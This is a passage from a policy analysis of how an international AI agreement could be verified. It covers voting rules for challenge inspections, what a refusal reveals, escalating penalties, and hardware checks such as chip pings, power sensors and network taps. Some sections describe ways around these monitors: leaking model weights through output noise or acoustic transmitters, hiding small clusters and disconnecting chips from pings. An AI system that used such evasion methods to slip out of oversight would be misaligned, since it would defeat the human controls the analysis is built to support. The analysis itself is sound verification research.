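| Rule | With the US / with China / uncommitted | Uncommitted votes the US needs | Result if they all abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention | 12 / 12 / 17 | None | Inspection goes ahead |
| Test ban | 15 / 15 / 21 | 16 | Stopped |
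| Iran deal | 2 / 2 / 4 | 3 | Stopped |
| AI draft (book) | 4 / 4 / 7 | 4 | Stopped |
| AI draft (paper) | 1 / 1 / 0 | China's own vote | Stopped |

Under the chemical convention, China's 11 allies and all 17 uncommitted members together would cast 28 votes, three short of the 31 needed to block an inspection. The results are the same if China accuses the United States.

Abstentions are common in votes like these. In 2011, the IAEA's 35-member board found Syria in non-compliance with 17 votes in favor and 11 abstentions. That was enough under the board's rules, but one vote short of a majority of all members. Many governments would have even more reason to abstain in a dispute between the two main suppliers of AI.

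Barring the suspect from voting does not help if approval takes a fixed number of votes from the whole council, because a vote against has the same effect as no vote. On the book's council, barring both accuser and suspect while still requiring eight votes would hurt the United States, which would lose its own vote and need five of the seven uncommitted members.

Under consensus, though, the ban would leave the accuser on the paper's council of two to decide alone, much as each side could under the INF Treaty. That rule is defensible between two equals, especially as the draft already limits each country to 20 inspections a year. As written, the paper's rule lets either power block an inspection of itself or a friendly country, so a third country hoping to hide a cluster would need a good relationship with only one of them.

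An AI agreement should therefore copy the chemical convention's blocking vote. 193 states joined that convention even though they could hardly ever stop an inspection under it, which suggests that governments would accept the same terms for AI. The evidence is limited, because no state has ever used the rule to make another open a site, and some may have joined expecting that none would.

### Abusive requests and limits on numbers

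If inspections go ahead unless a vote blocks them, weak requests can get through, so the system needs a safeguard against harassment. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that makes an abusive request may have to pay for the inspection. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it may also temporarily lose its right to request inspections or its council seat. Neither Article X of the book's draft nor the paper's version penalizes abuse.

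A government that demands an inspection in bad faith should have to pay for it, but should not be suspended. On a divided council, a suspect's allies could use an inspection that found nothing as a pretext for silencing the accuser. Any penalty should also require proof that the accuser knew its evidence was false. Honest governments will sometimes name an innocent building, and they will stop requesting inspections if they risk punishment each time.

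Quotas are a simpler restraint. The draft AI agreements limit how many inspections a country can receive, regardless of who requests them. In principle, a friendly state could use up that quota by requesting inspections of harmless sites, although the council would have to approve each request. Giving each requesting state its own quota would prevent this.

The test ban has no annual quota, but FAS notes that a state need not accept two inspections at once. An inspection can last up to 130 days, so one inspection could prevent inspections of every other site in the country for four months. An AI agreement should avoid that rule, since a violator could easily have two data centers.

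Twenty visits a year would achieve very little without good leads. If a country has 1,000 candidate buildings and one contains a hidden cluster, inspectors who choose at random have a 2% chance of visiting it that year. Even if they never visited the same building twice, they would need 25 years to reach a 50% chance. With a shortlist of 40 buildings that included the right one, they would have a 50% chance within a year.

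A thousand candidates is a realistic number. Scher and Thiergart put the number of data centers above about 5 megawatts in the hundreds or thousands, and cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI. Most random visits would therefore find only ordinary computers. A cluster disguised as a factory would not be on a list of data centers.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to shorten the list. Companies that supply specialized data center equipment could disclose what they have sold and where. Construction workers' social media posts and local news reports might also reveal a building site. At declared data centers, inspectors could compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

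### Alarms that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers that would start an inspection without an accusation from any state. They argue that verification cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse, because governments have held back from formal challenges when a great power backs the violator. But an automatic trigger would be pointless if a council still had to approve each inspection. The council should either have no vote or be able to vote only to stop an inspection.

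The number of false alarms would depend on how sensitive the triggers were. Suppose monitors check the electricity use of 1,000 buildings every day, and the readings follow a bell curve. If readings more than three standard deviations above average set off an alarm, innocent buildings would cause about 490 alarms a year. At four standard deviations, they would cause about 12. Real electricity use is less regular, because a cold week or a new production line can raise many readings at once, so the true numbers would be higher.

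Raising the threshold also makes cheating easier. A hidden data center that had drawn a steady 10 megawatts since it opened would never set off this alarm, because its power use would not change. Monitors would do better to compare each building's power use with its stated purpose. Discrepancies in chip sales would be good evidence that chips were missing, but they would not show inspectors where the chips were.

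Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a comparison of power and purpose flags 90% of hidden clusters and only 5% of innocent buildings. Among 1,000 buildings with one hidden cluster, it would flag about 50 innocent buildings, and each flagged building would have less than a 2% chance of containing the cluster. Inspectors who visited 20 flagged buildings would have about a 35% chance of reaching the cluster, compared with 2% if they chose 20 buildings at random. Nearly all their visits would still be to innocent owners.

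An alarm should therefore prompt questions before an inspection. If building plans, equipment purchases and customer records could clear nine in ten of the innocent buildings, about five would remain, and inspectors could visit them all. This step would have to be quick, because the questions would also warn a guilty owner. Automatic inspections should also have their own quota. Otherwise a government could use up the year's inspections by setting off 20 harmless alarms in January.

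### How much a refusal reveals

A guilty state has an obvious reason to refuse an inspection, but an innocent one may also refuse, to protect military or commercial secrets. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two possibilities. Suppose that 20% of suspected states are cheating, that 80% of the cheats would refuse, and that 20% of the innocent would. The probability that a state which refuses is cheating is

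*P* = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

Suppose that 20 of 100 suspected states are cheating, and that 16 of those 20 refuse inspection, as do 16 of the 80 innocent states. The probability that a state that refuses is cheating is then 16 in 32, or 50%. If managed access protects secrets well enough to cut the refusal rate among innocent states to 5%, only four of them refuse, and the probability rises to 16 in 20, or 80%. Managed access is usually described as a concession to the inspected state, but it also helps the accuser by making a refusal stronger evidence of cheating.

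The table adds two less favorable cases, again starting from 20%. The last column gives the probability of cheating after a state agrees to admit inspectors but before they inspect anything.

| Case | Cheats who refuse | Innocent states that refuse | Cheating, given a refusal | Cheating, given consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little protection for secrets | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Good managed access | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
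| Half of those cheats clean up and consent instead | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
| Innocent states fear an attack | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody has enough cases to measure the real ones, but they are still useful for comparing rules. For example, harsh penalties for refusal would probably push some cheats into the third row, where they agree to an inspection and use the notice period to delete files and remove servers. Consent would then be less reassuring.

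What a refusal proves depends just as much on the strength of the original suspicion. A building flagged by the power comparison starts with a probability of under 2%, and a refusal would raise it to only about 7%, or 22% with good managed access. If an automatic alarm is the only evidence, a refusal justifies little more than further questions.

### Testing the rule on Iraq and North Korea

Iraq no longer had weapons stockpiles when it obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s, though the obstruction looked like strong evidence that it did. Saddam Hussein had other reasons to keep inspectors out, including his own safety and his wish to hide Iraq's weakness from Iran. Suppose a government in his position would have obstructed inspectors 90% of the time if it had stockpiles and 80% if it didn't. Obstruction would then raise the probability that it had stockpiles from 20% to only 22%.

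The repeated refusals were also misleading. With the first set of numbers, one refusal raises the probability from 20% to 50%, a second to 80% and a third to 94%, but only if each refusal is independent of the others. If a ruler closes every security site because he fears a coup, the tenth refusal adds almost no evidence to the first.

Analysts also have to specify what they suspect a state is hiding. Iraq was hiding documents and knowledge rather than stockpiles. A state that refused to open a data center might be hiding a forbidden training run, a permitted military project or stolen commercial software.

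The evidence against North Korea was already strong before the refusal, because the plutonium and the waste did not match. If this mismatch put the probability of undeclared plutonium at 80%, the refusal raised it to 94%. Hans Blix had also offered to discuss protecting military secrets, which weakened the innocent explanation that North Korea refused in order to protect them. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test is consistent with the suspicion.

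Comparing North Korea with Iraq suggests that it is better to collect evidence before demanding entry. North Korea's refusal confirmed a case based on physical samples, while in Iraq many people treated obstruction as a substitute for evidence that inspectors did not have.

### Refusal as a violation in itself

The simplest legal rule is that refusing an inspection is a breach, whatever the building contains. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both follow this rule. Other members then do not have to prove what is inside, as with North Korea, and the rule is fair to a state that agreed to it in advance.

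The size of the penalty for refusing is harder to settle. A state with a forbidden cluster will refuse inspection if the penalty for refusing is lighter than the penalty for being caught. But if the penalties are equal, an innocent state that refuses inspection to protect a real secret faces a punishment meant for cheats. Good managed access reduces this problem because the state can protect its secret while still admitting inspectors.

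Members also have to decide whether the government or the company has refused. Most large data centers belong to companies, and a company may resist when its government does not. According to Asada, an owner who turns inspectors away faces a fine under Japan's chemical weapons law, so the inspection may not happen. A fine would be a small expense for a company hiding a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, and a government that fails to get a warrant in time would not necessarily be in breach. An AI agreement should require each member, before it joins, to pass a law that lets its courts issue a warrant within hours.

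If a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a facility in a country that has not joined, it must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, but it is not in breach if it can show that it tried. Under a similar AI rule, a technology company could avoid inspection by building in such a country. An AI agreement could instead forbid members and their companies to keep large clusters anywhere inspectors cannot go.

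Under the paper's AI draft, a refusal alone could lead the council to recommend "Protective Actions", including military strikes. The draft authorizes states to act by themselves only if there is credible evidence of activities aimed at building superhuman AI in breach of certain listed articles, which do not include the article on challenge inspections. The drafters should state outright that a refusal alone does not authorize a state to act by itself, because this is a valuable safeguard.

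### Presuming guilt

A presumption would go further and treat the suspicion as proved until the state let inspectors in. A cheat would then gain nothing by refusing, but the presumption would often be wrong. On the figures above, half of the states that refused would be innocent, or one in five with good managed access.

An error rate of one in five may be tolerable if the consequence is a pause in chip deliveries that ends when the state admits inspectors, but not if it is an air strike. The paper's draft already presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superhuman AI. If it also presumed that a state refusing inspectors had broken those limits, a refusal could legally lead to an attack even though nobody had seen any chips.

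Two other parts of the draft increase the danger. A state needs "credible information" to ask for an inspection and "credible evidence" to use force, and the draft defines neither. A government with enough information to ask for an inspection could easily claim to have enough evidence to attack. Members also promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression or answer it with reprisals, a rule also in the book's *Article XII*. The council would review the attack only after it had begun, and a nuclear power whose data center was bombed despite breaking no rules might retaliate before the review was finished.

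Iraq's case should make the drafters especially cautious about treating a refusal as proof of a violation. They list the American and British bombing of December 1998 as one of their precedents for Protective Actions. The bombing followed Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, although Iraq had destroyed its main weapons stockpiles seven years earlier.

Permitting force also makes a refusal weaker evidence of cheating. A state that fears an air strike has good reason to hide the layout of its data centers from foreigners, and Iran has cited security in refusing access since its nuclear sites were bombed. If this fear raised the share of innocent states that refuse from 20% to 40%, only one refusal in three would come from a cheater.

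### A ladder of deadlines and penalties

The remaining option is to respond in steps, each with a deadline. Trapp explains that under the chemical convention, members can restrict a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and take the matter to the United Nations, but only the Security Council can authorize force. The paper's draft also sets out steps, from deadlines for answering a concern to the council's penalties.

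Escalating in steps takes time, which is its main weakness, since the suspected building with 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's training limit in less than three days. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough that members will wait for a ruling before using force. But members may skip the milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that believes its rival is close to superhuman AI will think the situation is urgent.

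Under the test ban, the council's 96-hour deadline runs whether or not the suspected state has explained itself. As FAS observes, if the state stalls, the council may approve an inspection that a prompt answer would have prevented. An AI agreement could usefully adopt the same rule with a shorter deadline.

An agreement could also require the suspected state to cut power to the building for as long as it keeps inspectors out. Satellites could roughly check this from the heat of the roof and cooling towers, without revealing any of the state's secrets. The shutdown would be expensive for an innocent factory, but the owner could end it by letting the inspectors in. A shutdown would also interrupt any training run, at least at that site.

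If a state refuses an inspection for 24 hours, other members could stop delivering AI chips to it. After three days it could lose its council vote, and after a week it could face sanctions. Each penalty should begin automatically unless a large majority votes to stop it, so that the suspected state cannot veto it. The penalties should end when inspectors have had the access they asked for.

This ladder would put much more pressure on a small country than on either of those two. China can make some of its own chips, and sanctions between the two largest economies would hurt both. A great power might therefore refuse an inspection and accept the consequences. The other members would know that it had broken the agreement, and could decide whether to keep observing their own limits. They would still not know what was in the building, so a refusal by itself should never count as the "credible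 evidence" that permits an attack.

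## Whether checks built into hardware could replace challenge inspections

When a state refuses inspectors, other governments do not know what its chips have been used for. If verifiers had installed measuring devices before the dispute, those governments would depend less on the state's consent. At declared data centers, the devices could preserve evidence that a host could otherwise delete within minutes of receiving notice. But most of these devices have only been designed or tested in laboratories, and a state will not install them in a building it is hiding.

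### Signals from chips and sensors on their power supply

A chip can help prove its location by answering a signal, or ping, from a server at a known place. Signals cover about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond, so a fast reply means the chip is close by. An error of a third of a millisecond in the round trip shifts the estimate by about 20 miles, which is roughly the best accuracy to expect, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A ping can therefore show that a chip has left the country, but not which building it is in.

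Pings also do not show what a chip is computing. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would keep protected logs of their own activity. These logs could give the most detailed record, but Chinese inspectors would have to trust logs made by American chips, and older chips without the right security features might need replacing.

Sensors do not require anyone to trust the chip. Sensors on a building's power and cooling systems show roughly how hard its machines are working, and a sensor on an individual chip can reveal more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. Software was trained to recognize the current when the chip was idle or answering users' questions, and it flagged anything different. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among the permitted work, with a median delay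 of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. In two other 2026 studies that Kimpson describes, software learned from examples to recognize training. The software was right 97% to 98% of the time, but in one study its detection rate fell to 43% when the training was disguised in a way the examples did not include.

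Kimpson's result is promising, but it comes from one chip running a very small model. At the same false alarm rate, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,100 alarms an hour. Verifiers could ignore most of these by responding only when thousands of chips set off alarms together, as would happen in a large training run.

### How fingerprints preserve evidence

A network tap copies the traffic passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data center and the outside world. For each block of traffic, the tap computes a hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the data changes the fingerprint, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is meant to be practically impossible.

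The tap sends the verifier only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. Months later, an auditor can pick a fingerprint and demand the data behind it. The operator sends the data to a separate, secure facility, where machines rerun the work and compute the fingerprint again. If the new fingerprint matches the original, the data are genuine. The auditor learns whether the work was as declared without reading the data.

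This would solve much of the evidence problem at a declared site. The operator could still delete its files in minutes, but it could not hide the deletion because the fingerprints would already be outside the building. Altered data would not match the fingerprints. An auditor could ask for the data 24 days or a year later, and the delay would not help the operator.

Storage drives fail, so missing data would not prove that a forbidden training run took place. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would need to store at most 1.26 million terabytes a year. That would fill 45,000 drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. If 1% of the drives failed each year, an honest operator would lose 450. An agreement should therefore require a second copy, which would still be cheap, and treat any missing data as a breach.

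These audits would be much more efficient if the auditor had reason to suspect a particular period. Suppose an operator used its whole site for a forbidden run lasting 2.9 days. An auditor who picked random hours from the year and asked what the chips had been doing would need to check about 380 hours for a 95% chance of hitting the run. If an engineer had named the right week, six random hours from that week would be enough. The operator might claim that the chips were idle, but power sensor readings could contradict that. Demanding a particular week's data is in effect a challenge inspection of the records that requires no travel.

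Hardware checks would also protect the operator's secrets better than a visit would, although a verifier could try to guess short messages and compare the fingerprints of the guesses with those of the real traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could work out any meaningful message of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Fingerprinting the traffic in larger blocks prevents this.

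### Getting data past the taps

An operator could hide a stolen or forbidden model in the answers its data center sends to customers. Even if auditors recomputed the answers, small unpredictable differences between runs would leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. By Cankaya and colleagues' figures, 10,000 busy chips could leak 2 megabits a second this way. A 180-gigabyte model, the likely product of a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would take a little over eight days to get out, compared with 15 seconds over an unmonitored 100-gigabit line. Making the chips' answers exactly repeatable would remove most of the room for hidden information.

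An operator could also bypass the taps with hidden transmitters. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft, surveys the ways data could be sent out. In one experiment it cites, researchers used sound to send 17 megabits a second through more than 6 centimeters of steel. Sending out the same model at that speed would take 23 hours.

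MIRI proposes using metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors to limit these leaks to a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, sending the model would take nine years. The survey estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price, but the survey took only three weeks, and nobody has tested the whole system.

Unannounced inspections of the hardware are part of the same plan, and they are the main thing that visits would still add at a site with taps. Inspectors could look for cables that bypass the taps, open servers to find undeclared drives, and X-ray components or take them away to dismantle. MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one altered device as

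*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *p* is the share of devices that someone has altered and *n* is the number inspected. If 2% of the servers hold a transmitter, opening 100 finds one about 87% of the time. But one transmitter may be enough. If only one of a building's 1,250 servers has been altered, opening 100 has an 8% chance of finding it, and monthly visits would raise this to 63% over a year. Inspections can deter an operator from altering many servers, but sensors and jammers have to deal with a single well-hidden device.

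### How ready each technique is

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Technique | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location pings | Nvidia's tool, on more than 100,000 chips | Accuracy to a building; strong protection against faked replies |
| Activity logs made by chips | Some security features in current chips | Designs that a rival government would trust |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests | Tests on large clusters and against operators who adapt |
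| Taps on outside cables | Commercial parts and a slow software simulation | A working device and a pilot |
| Taps on cables between servers | Commercial parts for optical cables | Proof that they don't disrupt the network; hardware for copper cables |
| Counting chips by hand | Everything needed | Permission to enter |

Network taps are the best candidates for early trials. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on outside cables would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price, not counting the operator's storage. Optical taps between servers would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of that price and could detect training as it happens. Tapping copper cables would require new hardware that is at least a year from production.

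Location checks are further along because governments want to use them to enforce export controls. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its tracking tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the world's total at 20.2 million advanced AI chips, so the tool covers only about half a percent of them.

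A proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, would accept location pings, company statements or inspections as ways of tracking chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

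### Substitute or backstop

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical checks that are not ready. Baker and colleagues also think that a determined state could probably get around today's hardware checks, but for the near term they put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence than on site visits.

Baker and colleagues expect that in the longer term, chip logs, taps or sensors could each verify compliance alone, which would make visits rare. Koopmanschap and Barten would start with inspectors permanently on site, and expect that chips that need a renewable license to run would reduce the need for those inspectors. But they warn that if hidden sites are not found, verifiers will monitor only the computing power that states choose to show. Cankaya and colleagues' proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

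These views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different buildings. Consider three sites with 10,000 chips each.

If an engineer reports that a declared data center with working hardware taps carried out a forbidden run last March, an auditor can demand the data the taps recorded that month. Inspectors need to visit only if the operator cannot produce the data or someone suspects a hidden way around the taps. Without taps, a challenge inspection would probably arrive too late to find any logs. Taps would therefore replace most challenge inspections in cases like this, but inspectors would still need to make unannounced checks of the taps themselves.

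Another declared center has older chips that cannot keep trustworthy logs. Verifiers could add taps and sensors without replacing the chips, but a tap cannot fingerprint data that passed before it was installed. Scher and Thiergart are right that access can substitute until the devices are in place, provided it is regular. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and check the cabling. For example, the operator might have to divide the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text answers but would make it inefficient for the groups to train one model together. A single visit after an accusation would reveal much less, since the inspectors would again depend on whatever files the host had kept.

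The remaining site is hidden and has no taps, and its owner can disconnect the chips from any network that might ping them. If every registered chip has to respond to pings regularly, 10,000 that fail to respond would be a strong warning, but their last known location might be a warehouse in another country. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, finds that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) recommends combining pings with physical inspections to follow up leads. Inspectors still have to enter the building, and a challenge inspection works well there if possessing an undeclared cluster is an offense, because they only have to count the chips.

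Hardware checks are most useful for proving what declared chips have computed, which is what challenge inspections do worst. They cannot replace the right to enter an undeclared building, and preventing cheating at declared sites makes hidden ones more attractive to a violator.

### When smaller clusters are enough

Hidden sites become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centers. In its test sample, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. The electricity use of a site with 100 resembles that of an ordinary business, of which there are millions.

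Challenge inspections are less effective when there are more candidate buildings, because the right one is harder to pick. If inspectors visit 20 buildings at random each year, their yearly chance of reaching the right one is 2% with 1,000 candidates and less than 0.1% with 30,000. A faster timetable or better access would not improve those odds.

Hardware checks work better at known sites because they monitor each chip, whatever the size of the cluster. Smaller clusters would mean more owners to deal with and higher costs for verifiers, but the method would not stop working at any particular size. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect tracking from the factory to remain feasible, since so few companies make advanced chips and their memory. If every new chip were monitored from the factory, governments would only have to search for chips sold earlier.

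Those earlier chips would become more dangerous as training methods improved. If 370 chips could do the work of 10,000 in three years, the roughly one million chips with no traceable owner could supply 2,700 useful clusters instead of 100. Satellites could not reliably detect clusters of 370 chips.

Governments therefore have reason to start tracking new chips early and to look for missing ones while a useful cluster still needs a building that is easy to spot. These measures would still leave a gap if developers learned to train powerful models on ordinary graphics cards spread across many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude such cards from their analysis, and under a rule that covered only specialized AI chips, any graphics cards inspectors found would be legal.
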